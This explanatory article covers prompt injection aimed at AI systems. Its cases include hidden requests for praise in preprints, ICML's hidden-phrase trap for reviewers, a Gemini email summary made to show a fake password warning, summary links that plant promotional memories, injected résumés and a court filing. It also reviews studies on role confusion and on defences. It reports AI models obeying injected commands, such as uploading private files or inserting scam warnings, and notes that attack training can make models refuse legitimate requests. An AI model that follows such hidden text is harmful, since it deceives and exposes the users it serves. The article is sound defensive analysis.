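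A KAIST professor who co-authored one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the team would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice and did not tolerate it. A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The professor argued that many conferences ban AI reviews and that the hidden text would affect only reviewers who broke the ban.

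*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 preprints with hidden prompts by searching for typical phrases. The true number could be higher, because such searches miss prompts with unusual wording. The same search found none in published, peer-reviewed papers, but authors could have deleted the prompts after review.

### Does the hidden text raise scores?

Whether instructions to AI reviewers get a paper a better review depends on the model. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested instructions taken from real preprints and found no clear benefit, because the model already praised the paper without them.

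In the largest of these tests, Li and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from three conferences, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. They counted how often the score rose among papers that the same model had first scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows six models' results for the oldest and newest conferences.

| Model | Score rose, NeurIPS 2022 | Score rose, ICLR 2025 | Score reached 8, ICLR 2025 |
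|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 75.6% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

Newer models were not always safer, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, shows. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude may be partly noise. A harmless hidden sentence might also have raised a few scores, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

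The high rates for Gemini apply to only a small share of the papers. Before any manipulation, Gemini 3 Flash had already given at least 8 points to about 87 per cent of the ICLR 2025 papers, although a quarter of the sample had been rejected. The hidden text lifted 62.6 per cent of the remaining 13 per cent, or about 8 per cent of all the papers. The model's leniency would be a serious problem for a conference that relied on it, even if every author were honest.

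A reviewing system's design also affects how it responds to hidden instructions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several systems on 50 rejected papers with hidden manipulations. One detected the hidden text, perhaps because its model received each page as both text and an image, and the instruction appeared only in the text. Another changed its scores only slightly. It used a second model, which never received the instruction, to combine the reviews.

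### How ICML caught its reviewers

Li and colleagues report that ICLR responded by classifying hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct in its 2026 rules. ICML used hidden instructions on its own reviewers. Some of its 2026 reviewers were banned from using language models, while others could use one to understand a paper or polish a review. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or agreed to accept either policy.

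*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in every paper for a model to include two phrases in its review. A program picked the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. If both appeared in a review by someone under the ban, a person checked the review. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 per cent of the time.

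The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers, whom the authors had nominated to review as a condition of submitting. The statement originally linked the papers to all 506 reviewers. It was corrected on 26 March because the other 108 had no such link to a paper under review.

The figures are consistent with each other. The 497 papers were about 2 per cent of submissions, and the 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews. This implies roughly 25,000 submissions and 80,000 reviews, or about three reviews per paper.

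The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose an honest review happens to contain six of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among those six is:

(6 / 170,000) × (5 / 169,999) ≈ 1 in a billion

Across 80,000 reviews, that gives a false-match probability of about 0.00008. Picking the phrases at random for each paper keeps this probability low even if the phrases sound ordinary. It doesn't prevent matches from reviewers who find the hidden text and quote it to complain, so the manual check was necessary.

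The 1 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many reviewers broke the ban. It includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, and the trap mostly catches those who copy a model's review without editing it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a randomised comparison at the same conference, in which 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. The choice between the ban and the looser rule made almost no difference to scores and decisions. Enforcing the ban may therefore protect confidentiality and honesty more than it changes which papers are accepted.

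### Is a trap different from a manipulation?

The authors in 2025 and the organisers in 2026 used the same technique of hiding text from people and relying on a model to follow it. The strongest reason to judge them differently is what the text asked for. The organisers asked for two odd phrases, which identify a copied review without making it more favourable. The authors asked for praise, which helps them but can't show whether a model wrote the review. The Waseda professor's defence would be more convincing if the hidden text had asked for a harmless phrase and the authors had told the organisers about it.

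The organisers also had authority that an author lacks. ICML's reviewers had agreed to the ban, and the use of hidden text was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. An author who secretly influences a review is helping to judge their own paper, at the expense of other authors competing for a place.

But hidden text meant to catch reviewers who use chatbots can also harm innocent authors. The NeurIPS conference, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, used such text later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the text after converting a paper to a Word document. Auer initially rejected the paper, thinking its authors had put the text there, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers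 who contacted them not to penalise authors, but reviewers who didn't ask might have penalised them.

NeurIPS's phrases may also be more likely than ICML's to lead to false accusations, because one was "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same hidden text in all four of her assigned papers. If the phrases didn't vary between papers, the calculation above doesn't apply, and the organisers would need other evidence before accusing anyone. They declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

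Auer objects more broadly that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review needs. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of copied AI reviews. More than a fifth of reviewers under a ban admit to breaking it, so the need for trust is a weak argument against having any check. It is still a good reason to announce the check in advance. ICML's experience suggests this is possible, since the method was widely known and still caught 506 people.

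## Hidden instructions in emails, web pages and summary links

The white text in preprints could at worst get a paper a flattering review. The same technique can do more damage when an assistant reads someone's email or browses the web, because many assistants can also send messages, run programs and save notes for later.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the problem indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). The attacker puts instructions in a document that the assistant fetches while it works, rather than typing them into the chatbot as in a direct injection.

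### How a document's text can pass for the user's

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise today's emails. The program fetches the emails and pastes them below the developer's standing instructions, such as to keep summaries short, and the user's request. It also inserts markers to show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool such as the mail program.

The model receives all of this, including the markers, as one sequence of text. Nothing in the program prevents it from acting on words that follow the wrong marker, so it has to learn in training to treat a user's words as requests and an email's words as information.

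Emails make this harder because they are full of genuine requests. "Please send me the invoice by Friday" is an instruction to the person who received the email. A good summariser reports the request without sending the invoice, but a user may also ask the assistant to deal with such requests. The assistant therefore can't ignore every sentence phrased as an instruction, and has to work out who is giving each instruction and to whom.

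Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. An email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every assistant that summarises one of those inboxes. The assistants most at risk are those that can both read private data and act for the user.

### A false warning in a Gemini summary

Figueroa's *Phishing For Gemini* (2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. The attacker hides instructions in an email as white text on a white background, so the recipient sees only an ordinary message. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini also reads the hidden instructions and follows them, adding a security warning to the summary. In an example from TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature*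 (2025), the warning claimed that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a support number to call.

Gemini treats text in a stranger's email as an instruction, and the recipient may then mistake the resulting warning for one from Google. Many people would recognise the warning as a scam if it appeared in the email itself, but the summary shows it in Google's own interface, with nothing to connect it to the sender.

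The email needed no link or attachment, so a filter that examines only those would miss it. Google responded that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and to block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Google had seen no sign of anyone using the attack outside the demonstration. Blocking links doesn't help when the warning contains only a phone number. Removing invisible text before the model reads the email would have stopped this version of the attack.

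A month later, researchers showed that hidden instructions could affect more than Gemini's summaries. They put the instructions in calendar invitations, emails and the titles of shared documents. Search Engine Journal describes how, when a user asked about the day's schedule, the instructions could make Gemini open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment. Other versions leaked the subject lines of emails or deleted calendar entries.

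### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a second request to the link, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Hidden instructions in summary links can affect later conversations because many assistants now keep notes about their users. Suppose someone clicks the summary button under an article on the Velmora website. The assistant gives a useful summary, but it also follows a hidden instruction to save a note that Velmora is a reliable authority on batteries. When the user asks weeks later which electric bicycle to buy, the company's claim about itself enters the model's context as if it were the user's own preference.

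Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real companies in industries that included health and finance, and one company sold security products. Some prompts were written to save whole passages of marketing copy. Free software that generates such buttons probably helped the practice spread.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells an assistant and security software, but anyone can verify the practice by reading what such a link contains.

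The Gemini email and the summary links require different defences because the email's hidden text arrives as part of a document, while the link's text arrives as the user's own message. An assistant that separated users from documents perfectly would still follow the link's instructions, because the user did send that message, though probably without reading all of it. The assistant also can't refuse every request to remember a source as trusted, because a doctor might want it to do that for a particular medical journal.

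Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to look through their assistant's saved notes for anything suspicious. That is sound advice, but few people will look for a note they don't know exists. An assistant could instead ask the user before saving anything that favours a company or a source, while they still remember clicking the button.

Microsoft also warns that if an assistant has a note that a site is authoritative, it might give more weight to strangers' comments there. Microsoft didn't measure this, but it would make planted comments like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment more effective.

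### How common are hidden instructions?

Hidden instructions are rare on the web as a whole. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news stories about the subject. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

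Two services that scan internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table groups the instructions by apparent purpose, and some count towards more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by requesting meaningless output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
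| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these authors apparently want to annoy AI systems or keep them away from their pages. Even the figure for promotion comes in large part from a few sites. It includes 542 requests to cite a particular source, nearly all of which seem to come from one website that put the same notice on 540 pages.

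About half of the instructions were in response headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An assistant that gets only the page's text doesn't get these instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested instructions from the web on 13 models asked to summarise a page. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rates were between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure.

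These low rates partly reflect the quality of the attacks. Only 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the instructions, and most of them simply tell the AI to abandon its current task. Text written for a particular task can succeed far more often. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment by Torrielli and colleagues in which hidden requests for a positive review of a scientific paper worked more than 98 per cent of the time with both ChatGPT and Gemini. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

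Google has searched the same archive, which supplies two to three billion pages a month, for known prompt injection patterns. The scan covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the results included harmless pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. That increase is hard to interpret without the initial number of attacks. Google also found few of the advanced techniques that researchers have published.

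Hidden text is much more common in documents that an AI system may use to judge their author. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a detector that flagged it in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, or about 1 per cent. In validation, 86.1 per cent of flagged résumés did contain hidden injections. At that rate, about 280 of the 2,030 would be false alarms. The detector also misses some cases, and the paper gives 1 per cent as a conservative lower bound.

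### A hidden message to a court

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court. Tiny white text scattered through the document asked any AI model that processed it to agree with the motion. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes this as apparently the first confirmed prompt injection aimed at an American court.

The attempt failed because a court employee noticed unusual white space in the filing, and the court doesn't use AI to process documents anyway, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The judge let the case continue but ordered the plaintiff to file on paper from then on, reasoning that a secret message meant to influence a decision is improper even if it never reaches its target. In an earlier case in Brazil, a court fined two lawyers for hiding text that told the court's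 AI tools not to challenge their petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026).

The Connecticut plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of whether the court used AI. Some preprint authors made a similar defence. It fails in both cases because a favourable outcome, such as a ruling for the plaintiff, wouldn't reveal whether an AI had read the document.

404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it. When asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is a single trial, the motion may have been poor, and ChatGPT mentioned the text only after a question that suggested it was there.

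### Recognising a speaker by style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely much more on how a text sounds than on the markers. If models relied on the markers, a command in an email would carry no authority, however its author phrased it.

They used probes, the same kind of tool with which Pradhan and Goley looked for invalid statistics. To train them, the researchers took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in five different markers: for the developer, the user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer and the output of a tool. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only what each marker does to the model's activations. For any piece of text t, with activations h, a probe then gives the probability that the model represents it as the user's:

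Userness(t) = P(user | h)

The researchers next took users' messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output, as an email or web page would be. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent in the four models tested, whereas it should have dropped to about zero if the models had relied only on the marker. The probability for tool output never went above 20 per cent.

The developer's program inserts the marker, so an attacker can't change it, but the attacker can write in any style. Style makes a text seem to have the authority to give orders, much as the statistical report's register makes its claims seem more credible.

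To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command the same but used 212 versions of the text around it, some of which stated who was supposedly speaking. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70 per cent when it was highest.

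That is a correlation, and the surrounding text could have made the command more persuasive for other reasons. The pattern also held among versions that all attributed the command to the user, which makes this less likely. A separate test, using injected text that imitated how a model writes its own reasoning, provides more direct evidence about style. Rewriting that text in a neutral style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

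In another test by Ye and colleagues, however, all but one of the models obeyed an ordinary hidden command at most 2 per cent of the time, so something was protecting them. The researchers argue that models have memorised what familiar attacks look like without learning to track who is speaking. This would explain why models do well on standard tests and badly against people who keep trying new wording. But a probe can miss information that a model holds in another form, and the four models they probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may keep better track of the markers.

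If the explanation is right, training models on more examples of attacks will always leave gaps. This training can also make a model treat every request to upload a file as a possible attack, so it sometimes refuses a user who wants one uploaded.

### What the defences do

Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve indirect prompt injection permanently. Developers therefore combine several partial defences.

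One defense is to mark untrusted text more clearly. The web survey offers some support, since models obeyed hidden instructions less often when pages kept their structure. This seems to conflict with the finding that style overrides markers. A possible explanation is that a page's code changes how a sentence reads as well as where it appears to come from, since a command inside a block of code looks less like a person talking. Neither study tested this explanation.

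Developers also train models to rank instructions by origin, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above those in any document. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. Their own probes suggest that the later a passage comes in the developer's instructions, the less the model represents it as the developer's. Inserting extra markers made no difference.

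Filters look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Simple filters often flag harmless text. In the web survey, 57 per cent of phrase matches in the archive were harmless, and Google also got false matches from research papers and security blogs. A filter that blocked every match would hide useful pages from people who study these attacks. Trained classifiers can consider more context, but attackers can test their wording against them.

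The remaining approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the assistant can then do. For example, an assistant that can't send messages can't leak emails by forwarding them. After the calendar attacks, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions and checks on web addresses, along with classifiers. Confirmations help only if people read them, and an assistant that asks about every action soon stops being useful. Limiting the assistant's actions also doesn't stop the false password warning, because that attack relied on the user making a phone call.

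Anthropic combines the last two approaches in its coding product. One check inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and another blocks dangerous actions. If each check missed 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks would get past both. The figure could be higher, because an attack that looks like ordinary work may get past both.

### How well the defences perform

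How often hidden instructions succeed depends heavily on what the assistant is doing and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Attacks succeeded much more often when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

| Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
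|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.822²⁰). The actual figure was lower even after 200 attempts, so some test tasks must have been far harder to attack than others. Still, the success rate for single attempts greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

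Later models resist hidden instructions better, at least in coding. Anthropic's June system card, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), gives adaptive attacks a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. The September card reports that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every environment tested.

Fable 5.1 is also Anthropic's most robust model so far on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special safeguards against injection, while other companies' models may have had theirs switched on, so comparisons between companies are rough. In some scenarios, a safety classifier passed Fable's task to an older model, so the score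 there reflects the whole system more than Fable itself.

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks shows only how well it resists those attacks. Many published defences that looked nearly perfect in standard tests worked less well when attackers adapted their wording to them.

### Why blocking commands leaves false claims untouched

A product page has no good reason to tell an AI which bicycle to recommend, so a filter can reject such a command without any information about bicycles. But readers expect a product page to make claims about battery life, and to reject a false one, the filter would need information about how long the battery lasts. Like a false battery claim, the slanted abstracts contained no commands, yet they changed how models rated the treatments.

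The résumé study shows that a ban on commands would achieve little. According to Search Engine Journal, more than 90 per cent of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction, only blocks of keywords that made the applicant look better qualified. Most of the passages therefore weren't prompt injections by the definition used here.

*ResumeShield* (2026) reports that invented qualifications can also be more reliable than instructions, because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and employment before scoring it. An instruction may fit none of the fields and be lost, while an invented qualification goes into a field that counts towards the score. In controlled experiments that *ResumeShield* cites, self-promotion helped when applicants were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once self-promotion became widespread. Puerto and colleagues found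 the same pattern among edited product pages.

Saved notes raise a similar difficulty. A filter may catch the command to remember a company. But if the assistant saves the company's marketing copy anyway, the saved note contains claims about a product and no command for a filter to detect.

A system can catch hidden claims by comparing the text the model receives with what a person would see on the page. This works for both keywords and commands in white text. It would not catch an applicant who lists an invented degree in visible text, and neither would any filter for commands. The employer would have to ask the university.
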